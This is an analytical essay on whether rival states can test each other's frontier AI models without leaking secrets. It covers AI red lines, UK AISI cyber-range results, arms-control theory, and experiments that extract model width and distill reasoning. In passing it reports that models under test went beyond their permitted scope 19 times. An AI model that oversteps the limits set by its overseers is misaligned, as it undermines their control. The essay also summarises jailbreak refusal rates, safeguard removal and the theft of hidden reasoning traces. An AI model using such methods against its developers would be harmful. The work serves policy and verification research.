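# The security costs of letting a rival state test frontier AI models

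## What a rival would test and what it could learn

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and American and Chinese companies build the leading ones. Scientists from both countries have proposed limits on what such models may do. An agreement between rival states is worth little if neither side can check the other, and the direct way to check is for each state to test the other's models. A state that lets a rival test its models (the host state) shows the rival whether it is complying, but it may also reveal how the models work, how capable they are and where their defenses fail.

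### Red lines, and why someone has to run the model

A behavioral red line is an agreed limit on what a model may do or be able to do. The second International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS), held in Beijing on March 10 and 11, 2024, produced a prominent list of them. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organizers' account of the meeting, says the participants included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. It also says that the participants presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials on the second day, and that the officials received it with enthusiasm.

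IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets five red lines. No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and take part. None should act to unduly increase its own power. None should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. None should be able to independently carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. None should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross any of the other four lines.

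Most of these lines concern what a model can do. A model that has never attacked anyone may still be over the line, so watching its public behavior will not settle the matter. A model consists of its weights, a very long list of numbers learned in training, and whoever holds them can run and alter the model. Nobody can yet tell from the weights alone whether a model could break into a bank, so someone has to run it to find out.

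The wording also needs work before anyone can test against it, because it is unclear how serious "serious" is. OpenAI's internal rules are closer to something a tester could use. OpenAI counts a model as "Critical" for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems and build working attacks on them. A model also qualifies if it can devise and execute new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. But even with a precise threshold, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a state may prove that a model scores below some number on a risk test and still need a separate analysis of whether the number tracks the danger.

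The Beijing participants wanted developers to bear the burden of proof and domestic regulators to enforce the red lines, with an international audit of each country's rules. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from a later meeting in Venice, would also have developers make their case to their own authorities. This works as long as each state trusts the other's regulator, but a state that does not will want to run its own test.

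### One test, step by step

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, uses cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks, to test whether models can carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI has described one such test, which began in July 2026. AISI told the models to act as cybersecurity experts, break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". The instructions listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope. AISI gave the models live internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It also switched off the classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests, to measure the models' underlying ability. The test carried some risk, and AISI identified 19 events in which models went beyond its scope.

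A tester can score a model as pass or fail, or count the steps it completed. An older range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

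The number of attempts matters a great deal here. A model that succeeds three times in ten will fail a single attempt 70% of the time, and it will fail five in a row about 17% of the time. A tester with one try would probably have reported that Mythos Preview could not do it. The version matters too: a later checkpoint of the same model finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

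Elicitation is the work of drawing out the most a model can do, through prompts, tools or further training. One of the most effective ways to do this is to let the model work longer. Testers usually cap this work in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when it raised the cap from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rose by roughly the same amount each time the cap doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, which works out at a little over five percentage points per doubling.

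McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, found large gains from more inference compute in mathematics and other fields as well, though the size of the gains varied considerably between benchmarks. They concluded that a low score may reflect the test's set-up rather than the model's limits, and that the risk of understating ability can grow as models improve.

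A single success shows that the model can do what a red line forbids, but repeated failures show only that this tester did not get the model to do it with the budget and tools it had. A tester that finds nothing therefore always has a legitimate reason to ask for more time and deeper access, and the host can never be sure that this is the tester's real reason.

The institute's hardest range shows how much a good test can establish. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network had stronger security controls than its predecessor and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards off, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all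 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Constantin also reported that AISI had spent five months building the range and expected it to hold for much longer.

Without their safeguards, then, these models appear to cross the Beijing line on cyberattacks, or come very close to it. The Beijing wording doesn't specify whether models should be judged with their safeguards on or off, and the answer determines how much access a tester can demand.

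### Five things the owner may want to keep

A test like this one tells the tester much more than whether the model passed. The most serious possible loss is the weights, since a rival that copies them has the model. Knowing the model's size and architecture, the mix of training data, and how the developer prepared it would help a rival build its own model, though not copy this one.

The level of ability is harder to protect because it is what the test measures. A result such as "a hardened network for $168 and a night's work" is useful intelligence to a rival's military planners, whether or not any treaty forbids it.

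Testing could also expose secret weaknesses in the safeguards. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model past its restrictions, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. A rival could learn little from the percentage, but a list of the prompts behind the remaining 8.5% would show it which jailbreaks work.

Finally, the test itself can produce dangerous outputs. Some cyber tests have the model look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware instead of simulations. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, includes one such set of challenges. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard ones, against 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. SecurityWeek reported that in another evaluation Astra found two zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers. A state that reads the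 log of such a test learns about the flaws too and can use them against anyone who runs the software.

### What each level of access gives away

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into black-box (prompts in, answers out), grey-box (a limited view of the internals) and white-box (full access to the internals). These categories include several kinds of access that expose quite different secrets.

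A tester that sees only the model's answers has about the same access as a customer. It can prove a violation if the model does the forbidden thing, but it can gather only weak evidence of compliance, because it can try only a small fraction of the possible prompts and because a refusal can look like an inability. The tester also learns roughly how capable the model is, and it can save the answers and train its own model on them, a technique known as distillation.

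Access to output probabilities lets a tester measure a model's behavior more precisely. A model generates one token at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. If the token that begins a dangerous answer has a probability of one in 10,000, a tester who sees only answers would need thousands of samples to notice it, but could read the figure directly from the output probabilities. Charnock and colleagues note that these probabilities can also let a tester work out details of the model's size and architecture.

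Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This visible reasoning helps the tester distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that refuses or holds back, and it may reveal dangerous plans. It also gives the tester worked solutions, which are more useful for distillation than answers alone.

Removing the safeguards means switching off the filters and, in the fullest form, supplying a version of the model that was never trained to refuse harmful requests. The tester can then measure what the model is able to do. If the tester is a rival state, the trouble arguably begins at this level, because the rival's staff have a working attack tool for the length of the test and keep whatever it produces. By comparing results with and without the safeguards, they also learn where the safeguards fail. Charnock and colleagues class all this as black-box access because the tester cannot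 see the model's internals. That is a sensible technical classification, but it is a poor guide to the harm a hostile tester could do.

In fine-tuning, the tester trains the model further on examples of its own choosing. This can bring out abilities that prompting does not, so it gives a more reliable upper bound on what the model can do. That matters for a treaty because the host, or a thief, could also fine-tune the model after the inspectors leave. The tester also learns which training removes the safeguards and how little of it is needed.

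Internal activations are the values that a model computes on the way to an answer. A tester who can read them may find signs of behavior such as lying, which is relevant to the Beijing line about deception. A tester who can also change them may uncover abilities that question-and-answer testing misses. But Charnock and colleagues warn that this kind of access makes it easier to reverse-engineer the model and possibly to recover some of its weights.

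A rival that has the model's weights can run any test it wants, on its own machines and for as long as it likes. This gives it the strongest evidence available about the model. But handing over the weights is irreversible, because even if the rival promises to delete its copy, the host has no good way to confirm that it did.

Charnock and colleagues are fairly optimistic about these risks. They argue that developers can keep the model on their own servers, supervise testers on site and bind them with non-disclosure agreements. But the testers they consider are professional evaluators with reputations to protect and contracts that a court can enforce, and a foreign intelligence service has neither. The technical safeguards may carry over to rival states, but most of the legal ones will not. Even trusted outsiders currently get little access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes third-party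 access as often limited to black-box queries and dependent on the developer's discretion.

### The tester has secrets too

A tester's questions show what it knows and what it fears. From a set of questions about one route to a pathogen, the host can infer that the tester thinks the route could work. From a simulated power grid, it may learn how the tester's own grid is laid out. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, written on the eve of the May 2026 summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, Singer (2026) urged the United States and China to discuss how to test for extreme risks, but argued that neither side should share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology that could increase the risks, or explain how it prompts models to disclose sensitive data. A host that has seen the questions can also train its model to fail them.

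The two states would therefore disagree over whose computers to use, because the host can record every question if the model runs on its machines, while the weights leave the country if the model runs on the tester's. Wherever it runs, a test covers only the model that the host presents, which is why Baker and colleagues treat the search for undeclared AI activity as a separate task.

Arms control scholars call it the transparency-security tradeoff when information that proves a state's compliance can also be used against that state. For frontier models, the question is whether any form of access would let a rival verify that the host's model does not cross a red line without exposing more than the host will accept, and whether a neutral tester would make such access easier to find.

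## Theory: when inspection costs more security than it buys

Two political scientists, Coe and Vaynman, developed a formal theory of the transparency-security tradeoff with warships and missiles in mind. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) starts with the cost of arming. States spent about $2.7 trillion on their militaries in 2016, or 2.2% of world output. Two rivals could both be richer and keep the same balance of power if they cut their spending together, yet they rarely agree to do so. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, but Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete because a state that wants to prove its compliance can let the other side inspect it.

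Their explanation is a tradeoff between detecting cheating and protecting the inspected state's security. A team that searches a military base for banned weapons also learns how to attack the base. Inspection therefore has to reveal enough that cheating would likely be caught, but not so much that the inspecting state gains an advantage worth breaking the agreement for. When inspection reveals a great deal, even the minimum one state needs to be satisfied is more than the other can safely allow, and both arm instead.

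### The model

Coe and Vaynman model this as a game of many rounds between an inspecting state and a host. In each round the inspecting state either offers the host a settlement of their dispute or takes costly action against it, such as war, sanctions or an arms build-up. The host decides whether to admit inspectors and, if it accepts the offer, whether to arm in secret. An attempt to arm costs the host k and succeeds with probability λ. The inspecting state detects the attempt with probability τ, which is higher if the host has admitted inspectors.

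The host will keep its word only if cheating does not pay:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. G is how much better off the host would be with the new weapons than under punishment, and δ is a discount factor slightly below 1, because a gain in the next round is worth a little less than a gain now. The left-hand side is what the host risks by cheating. S is the largest reward the other state can offer for compliance, and the host loses it if its cheating is discovered. In the model, this happens if the attempt succeeds, since new weapons are assumed to become known at once, or if it fails and the other state notices.

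The inequality sets a minimum for τ, which rises if the host can arm faster or would gain more by arming. If spies and satellites already provide that minimum, the two states can agree without any inspection. If they do not, an agreement depends on what inspection reveals. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspection revealed only whether the host was complying, an agreement would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the host could keep opening up until detection was good enough without making itself less secure. Mistrust alone therefore does not prevent an agreement as long as the host can tolerate the security risk of being watched.

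When inspection does leak sensitive information, openness has a maximum as well as a minimum. Above the maximum, the inspecting state would rather use what it has learned to attack the host, or to arm against its weak points, than keep the agreement. The host foresees this and refuses to allow that much openness. The two states can agree only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

### An illustrative example

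A host state is deciding whether to let a rival test its AI models. The numbers in this example are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. The host would gain 40 by secretly building a forbidden model and lose 100 if it were caught. The expected loss equals the gain when the chance of detection is 0.4, so the tests must detect cheating with at least that probability to deter it. The agreement as a whole is worth 30 to the host, so it will accept up to 30 in harm from leaks.

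| Access | Chance of detecting cheating | Loss from leaks | Detects enough? | Safe enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0.2 | 10 | No | Yes |
| Fuller access | 0.5 | 45 | Yes | No |
| Weights | 0.8 | 90 | Yes | No |

No level of access makes an agreement possible, even though both states would be better off if they made one and both kept it. Suppose a new tool lets the tester run the same tests with fuller access but cuts the loss to 20. The tool detects nothing extra, but it makes the agreement possible, and the host has a net gain of 10.

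Better spying would also make answers-only testing sufficient. Suppose the rival's intelligence agencies have a 0.3 chance of detecting the forbidden model on their own, and that spying and testing fail independently. The chance that both miss it is 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56. The combined chance of detection is then 0.44, which is enough, and the host loses only 10.

The example simplifies the theory by subtracting the leak directly from the host's gains. In the model, a leak hurts the host only if conflict follows, and the maximum is the point at which the inspecting state is tempted to start one. The example's approach is probably closer to the truth for AI, because a rival that learns how to train a better model profits from it in peacetime, even if it never breaks the agreement.

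### Where frontier models differ from missiles

Coe and Vaynman also assume that inspectors who could go anywhere at any time would be certain to detect cheating. This assumption fits AI badly because, even with a model's weights, testers who fail to draw out an ability cannot be sure that it is absent. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call this an asymmetric burden of proof. An agreement on red lines could therefore fail even if testing leaked nothing.

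In the model, the host can also regain its earlier security by expelling the inspectors. This is roughly true if they have learned the position of a mobile missile, which the host can move, but plainly false if they have copied AI weights.

Coe and Vaynman also assume that new weapons become known at once, on the grounds that the host will want to use them in bargaining. But a state whose model can find unknown software flaws has good reason to keep that ability secret, since its targets would otherwise fix the flaws. If a state can cheat successfully without being exposed, the left-hand side of the inequality shrinks and the tester needs a higher τ to compensate.

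The theory leaves out a benefit of testing that favors agreement. A host that is unsure what its own AI model can do learns something useful from a good test. In the theory, states arm deliberately, whereas a developer can train an AI model that crosses a red line without knowing it. AISI, after all, expected its hardest cyber range to remain unsolved for much longer than it did.

### The historical evidence

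Coe and Vaynman test the theory on the interwar years, the Cold War, and Iraq, which they argue obstructed UN inspectors to protect Saddam Hussein's regime rather than its weapons. The interwar case is the cleanest because the same states negotiated over several kinds of weapons with different results. They limited large warships in the Washington and London naval treaties without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would hear of any being built.

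Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, because civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to making bombers and conscription could quickly fill an army. The Allies had shown that inspection was feasible by supervising Germany's disarmament under the Treaty of Versailles. Even the French, who were inclined to be strict with Germany, admitted that the supervision had worked. But Britain would not accept inspectors on its soil, and the powers never agreed on limits for these forces.

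The Cold War evidence is harder to interpret. Talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964, but the superpowers agreed to limit long-range missiles in the early 1970s. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, put more weight on a change in where the Soviet Union kept its missiles. By the late 1960s it was putting them in underground silos while its space rockets stayed on open launch pads, so American analysts could easily tell the two apart. Either change would make cheating easier to detect from outside, so both explanations fit the theory, but it is unclear from this case which mattered more.

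The arms races in these three settings make up almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, but this share does not show how much of the spending the tradeoff caused.

Rivals also fail to agree for other reasons. Maurer, in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), counts advantage as one of the things states want from arms control, alongside disarmament and stability. Coe and Vaynman reply that a state bent on superiority should still prefer to get it cheaply, through an agreement. Even if so, advantage matters for AI in a different way, because a state could propose mutual testing chiefly to get a look at the other side's models. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* raises the more basic difficulty that verification matters only once both sides are seriously open to a deal. Domestic politics may decide whether they are. According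 to New Books Network, Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), explains how uncertainty from a change of leader or from social unrest can make arms control possible. A workable level of inspection is enough to produce an agreement in the model, but in practice it is probably at best a necessary condition.

### What makes the tradeoff severe

Harack and colleagues apply the theory to AI and name three things that determine how severe the tradeoff is. The most obvious is how sensitive the information is. A developer can publish its model's refusal rate without much worry, but not its weights.

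It also matters how much an inspection reveals beyond whether a state is complying. A method that revealed only compliance might involve no tradeoff. Inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention would be at the other extreme. The convention has no formal means of verification, partly because inspectors would have to learn a great deal about the civilian biotechnology industry, possibly including its trade secrets.

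The last factor is what the rival already knows from spying, since an inspection cannot leak a secret the rival already has. An AI developer with poor security therefore has less to lose from a test than one with good security, because the rival may already have stolen the weights.

When a red line is defined by capability, even a very narrow test can't fully protect the host's secrets. In most arms control, the secrets worth protecting are closely related to what inspectors check but separate from it. Here the two partly overlap, because the test measures an ability that the host would like to keep secret. Even a tool that returned only a pass or a fail would reveal some information about that ability.

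Harack and colleagues nonetheless expect workable tradeoffs for most of the agreements they study. They estimate that states cannot yet verify rules about what data centers compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. They expect verification for AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even then.

### Technologies in the dead zone

Vaynman and Volpe are much gloomier. They sort technologies by how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian uses, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use them. Inspectors need more access to detect a violation when the uses look alike, and each inspection exposes more information unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widely used. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of the two the "dead zone", and expect arms control to fail there.

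They check this against 24 military technologies, some of which changed category over time, giving 29 episodes. Five fall in the dead zone: cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. States agreed on limits for only one of these, biological weapons, in a convention that has no verification. The uses of nuclear technology are just as hard to distinguish, since a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. But nuclear technology has few uses and is separate from most other military and industrial activity, and states have let inspectors in.

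Space technology moved into the dead zone as it matured. In the 1960s American intelligence could identify what Soviet satellites were for, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 needed no inspections. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and armed forces and businesses increasingly depended on satellites. In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, the Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused, but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify that the shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the information disclosed by inspections could create "an unacceptable risk".

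Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the same zone and call the obstacles to controlling it insurmountable. AI does resemble the space case, but their data can't support so strong a conclusion. They studied only five episodes and excluded technologies that only enable or improve other weapons, which is how they describe AI.

A red line on capability also means the tester only has to find out whether a model can do something, not whether its owner intends it for civilian or military use. But a strict ban on the ability would also rule out useful work, since a model that can find flaws in order to fix them can also find them in order to attack.

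For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate behavior and watch for its effects instead of limiting capabilities, so nobody would need to inspect the model. They acknowledge that the other side could then respond only after the damage is done. Waiting that long may be tolerable for a minor cyberattack, but hardly for a biological weapon.

### Building the tests together

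Rivals might find it easier to start by jointly developing verification methods, before either tests the other's models. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025) considered four risks of such joint research: it could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose secrets, or give the rival an opening for sabotage. They judged research on verification methods and shared protocols less challenging than work on infrastructure or evaluations.

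Evaluations did worse partly because good elicitation also makes models more useful. Telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks, and some developers now build the instruction into their products. A state that shares its best elicitation methods may therefore help the rival improve its models. A precise test of a dangerous ability would also let anyone trying to build that ability measure their progress. The risk depends on the subject, however. Bucknall and colleagues see much less danger in joint work on whether models produce false or biased content than on cyberattacks.

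Verification research is safer because the two sides can limit it to claims whose content they both already know. The Open Skies Treaty similarly let states fly over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. But designing checks for AI chips may require detailed knowledge of the chips, and a dishonest research partner could plant a backdoor that later lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

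These ratings are reasoned judgments, not measurements, and they concern joint research, which is much less intrusive than a rival state testing one's models. Bucknall and colleagues note that joint testing exercises may require privileged access to the models, which a partner could then compromise. If evaluations are already among the harder areas for joint research, tests between rivals are presumably even harder.

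### The leader and the follower

Two states can grant each other the same access and lose very different amounts of security, because the leader in AI has more worth copying. According to Bucknall and colleagues, one reason a leading state may refuse to cooperate at all is that the follower could use what it learns to close the gap. In the example's units, the leader might lose 45 from fuller access and the follower only 15. The follower could then sincerely offer a reciprocal arrangement that the leader would have to refuse, and each might take the other's position as a sign of bad faith.

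A leader can still share things that do not reveal its lead. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorized detonation of a nuclear weapon. Both sides wanted to avoid an accident, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

Inspection could expose the follower's weakness, as Britain feared it would between the wars. The Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and that this was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. Britain had promised under the Treaty of Locarno to help defend France against Germany, and ministers worried that inspections would show the French how little the promise was worth. Tests could similarly embarrass a state that has exaggerated its progress in AI, and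 it could lose bargaining power even if its models passed every test. But a follower whose best models are open-weight, meaning that anyone may download their weights, has already exposed most of what a test of them could reveal.

A country's political system may matter as much as its rank. Coe and Vaynman found that the United States, whose open society already revealed a lot to Soviet observers, tended to favor inspections during the Cold War, while the more secretive Soviet Union tended to resist them. If the leader in AI were also the more open society, its rank and its openness would have opposite effects on its willingness to accept inspections. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to let both states arm, and the main results still hold. In mutual testing, then, a level of access has to be safe for both states, so the one with more to lose will usually set the limit.

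### The missing numbers

The theory identifies the quantities negotiators have to compare but does not supply their values. In the example, the two states could have agreed without any new tool if the loss from fuller access had been 25 instead of 45. Nobody has a comparable figure for a real frontier model, so the theory cannot settle whether Harack and colleagues or Vaynman and Volpe are closer to the truth.

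Coe and Vaynman rely on what officials believed at the time of past negotiations. That is reasonable for explaining the officials' decisions, but officials can misjudge the danger. When the superpowers first discussed banning intermediate-range missiles, in the early 1980s, both thought thorough inspections would expose too much. They signed a treaty with inspections in 1987. Negotiators had narrowed the inspections by then, but Soviet political leaders had also concluded that their military was objecting more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect Soviet power.

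AI companies and security agencies will supply most of the estimates of the security losses from a foreign test, and they may have similar reasons to exaggerate. But researchers can measure at least some of these losses experimentally by querying a commercial model and seeing how much of it they can recover from the answers.

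## Experiments: what can be extracted by querying a model

In March 2024, two research teams independently reported that a paying customer could work out part of a commercial model's internal design from its output probabilities. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) tested this on five OpenAI models with the company's permission. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) tested it on gpt-3.5-turbo, a popular OpenAI model at the time.

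### Why output probabilities reveal a model's width

Before a model chooses its next token, it condenses what it has read into a list of numbers. The length of this list is the model's width. The last layer of the network turns the list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a fixed formula turns the scores into probabilities. In symbols,

s = Wh

where h is the internal list of d numbers, s is the list of v scores, and W is the last layer, a table of v × d weights. The vocabulary is much larger than the width. GPT-4 has about 100,000 tokens to choose from, while the models in these two studies had widths from several hundred to several thousand.

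Suppose a toy model has three tokens, a width of 1 and a last layer of (2, −1, 3). If the internal number is 1, the scores are (2, −1, 3), and if it is 5, they are (10, −5, 15). Each output has three numbers, but all possible outputs lie on a single line, so an observer who plots enough of them can tell that they depend on only one internal number. If the width were 2, the outputs would lie on a plane. In general, the outputs of a model of width d lie in a space of d dimensions, however large the vocabulary is. Probabilities also reveal the width, because their logarithms equal the scores apart from a shared constant. Once an observer has collected d independent outputs, every further output is a combination of them, so the observer can find the width by counting the independent outputs.

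Carlini and colleagues tested the method on six open models with published widths and came within one of the true width for five of them. They then found the widths of OpenAI's ada and babbage models (1,024 and 2,048) for $1 and $2. Finding the widths of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo cost $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed both of those widths and asked the team not to publish them. For $4 and $12, the team also recovered the entire last layer of ada and babbage, up to an unknown mixing of its columns. They estimated that recovering the same layer of the two gpt-3.5-turbo models would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but did not do it, to protect the weights.

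Finlayson and colleagues spent less than $1,000 to estimate the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096. The figure is partly a guess, because they measured 4,600 to 4,650, assumed that faulty outputs had inflated the count, and rounded down to the nearest power of two.

The loss to OpenAI was small. Width is a rough guide to a model's size, but Finlayson and colleagues argue that knowing it does not help a competitor improve its own model. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the last layer. They also saw no obvious way to extend the attack past that layer, because the computation below it is not linear. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) finds that outputs can show whether the model has an information bottleneck one layer deeper, but this design detail is far from enough to recover the weights.

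After Carlini and colleagues warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the method or make it more expensive. According to *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026), major models no longer accept the queries the method used. A host can also disguise a model's width. Carlini and colleagues made a model of width 768 appear to have a width of 1,024 by adding faint noise in extra dimensions.

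A treaty tester might have a legitimate reason to want access to output probabilities restored, because the space in which a model's outputs lie is also a signature of the model. Finlayson and colleagues found that an output from one training checkpoint of a small open model fitted that checkpoint but not the ones just before and after it. A tester could use such a signature to check, without holding any weights, that the model the host deploys is the one it presented for testing. The check is incomplete, since a host could retrain the rest of the model and leave the last layer unchanged. Still, a host that withholds output probabilities to protect its design also removes an easy safeguard against substitution.

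### How far distillation gets

In distillation, researchers call the model that supplies the examples the teacher and the model that trains on them the student.

The best-known small experiment is *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which collected 1,000 hard questions with the reasoning and answers of a Google Gemini model, and trained an open-weight student on them for 26 minutes on 16 chips. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) tested a harder case, in which the company hides the reasoning. The researchers put 10,000 questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini for $173, had a model of their own write plausible reasoning for each answer, and trained students on the result. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues, 2026) used 40,000 explanations of chemical reactions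 by Kimi K3, an open-weight model, to train two students of different strength.

| Teacher | Examples | Student's size (weights) | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | 32 billion | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 26.7% | 56.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | 32 billion | PhD-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 49.0% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10,000 | 7 billion | Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 71.2% | 76.0% |
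| GPT-5.4 mini | 10,000 | 7 billion | Physics, chemistry and mathematics (JEEBench) | 28.3% | 43.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10,000 | 7 billion | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 28.9% | 28.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 40,000 | 8 billion | Products of chemical reactions | 1.2% | 31.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 40,000 | 27 billion | Products of chemical reactions | 26.3% | 79.0% |

The AIME has 30 problems, so the student in the first row went from 8 correct answers to 17. Its teacher got 18. Forcing the student to think for longer during the test raised its score from 15 to 17. Only 54% of the teacher's 1,000 solutions were correct, which suggests that the student was learning how to work through a problem more than learning answers. The choice of questions also mattered, since training on a random thousand from the same pool gave much worse results.

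Training on more examples helps, but with sharply diminishing returns. Muennighoff and colleagues compare their student model with one that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 examples from its R1 model. DeepSeek's student scored 72.6% on the AIME, 16 points higher than theirs, but led by only 1.3 points on MATH500 and 2.5 points on GPQA Diamond. The comparison is rough because the two students had different teacher models.

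The GPT-5.4 mini results are less damaging to OpenAI than they look, because the copier could have got similar results from an open model. Zhang and colleagues used DeepSeek's R1, whose reasoning is open to everyone, to train the model that wrote the missing reasoning. When they trained the student on R1's own reasoning, without querying GPT-5.4 mini, it scored 72.2% on MATH500, 43.7% on JEEBench and 33.2% on LiveCodeBench. Adding GPT-5.4 mini's answers raised the score on one of the first two benchmarks by about four points, left the other unchanged, and lowered the LiveCodeBench score by four points. When the copier had only a weak model to start from, those answers raised the student's JEEBench score from 19.7% to 31.6%. Distillation seems to be worthwhile when the teacher is well ahead of anything the copier can already get, so a state far behind the frontier has more to gain from a test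 than one close to it.

Hiding the reasoning offers some protection. Zhang and colleagues found that a student model trained on GPT-5.4 mini's answers without the reasoning got slightly worse at mathematics and lost almost all its ability to program. But in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) recovered hidden reasoning from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, though they could no longer do so after they told the companies. A treaty tester may not need to steal the reasoning, because it has good grounds to ask for it.

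### What passes to the student and what does not

In the chemistry experiment, the gain from training depended heavily on the student model. Both students trained on the same explanations, but the smaller one gained 30 points and the larger one 53. The larger one also beat its teacher, Kimi K3, which scored 57.4%. That comparison somewhat favors the student, because Kimi K3 was given the correct product when it wrote the explanations, and because the data often omit a reagent that a trained student learns to fill in. Even so, on one class of reactions the smaller student learned almost nothing, while the larger reached 42.7%. A rival state would presumably use its best model as the student, which would be far stronger than either of these.

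The smaller student's knowledge was also brittle. When Aneesh and colleagues told it that its answers were wrong, whether or not they were, it gave up 22% to 32% of its correct ones. When they neutrally asked it to review its work, it gave up only 3% to 6%. They did not run this test on the larger student.

Student models learn skills from a teacher model more easily than they learn facts. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026), students learned to combine facts they already had, and correctly answered 79% of problems of kinds that were not in their training. But they picked up few of the facts that only the teacher had, correctly answering 13% of simple questions about them and 0.5% of questions that required a chain of them. The models were small, and this kind of distillation usually needs the teacher's output probabilities. A tester that wants a particular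 fact would have to ask the model for it, and would then have the fact in its log without needing to train a student.

A strong model's skills can sometimes be passed to a weaker one without any training. *D-Skill* (2026) compares how a strong and a weak model handle the same tasks and turns the differences into written instructions for the weak one. This closed 75% to 95% of the gap between them on spreadsheet work, simulated household tasks and chess puzzles. *Artifact Distillation* (2026) tested a similar method, with weaker results. Notes from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 closed half the gap for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 on a spatial task and none of it on competition mathematics, where the gap was widest. The notes helped only when they described a recurring step that the weaker model was leaving out, and they could not make up for ability it lacked.

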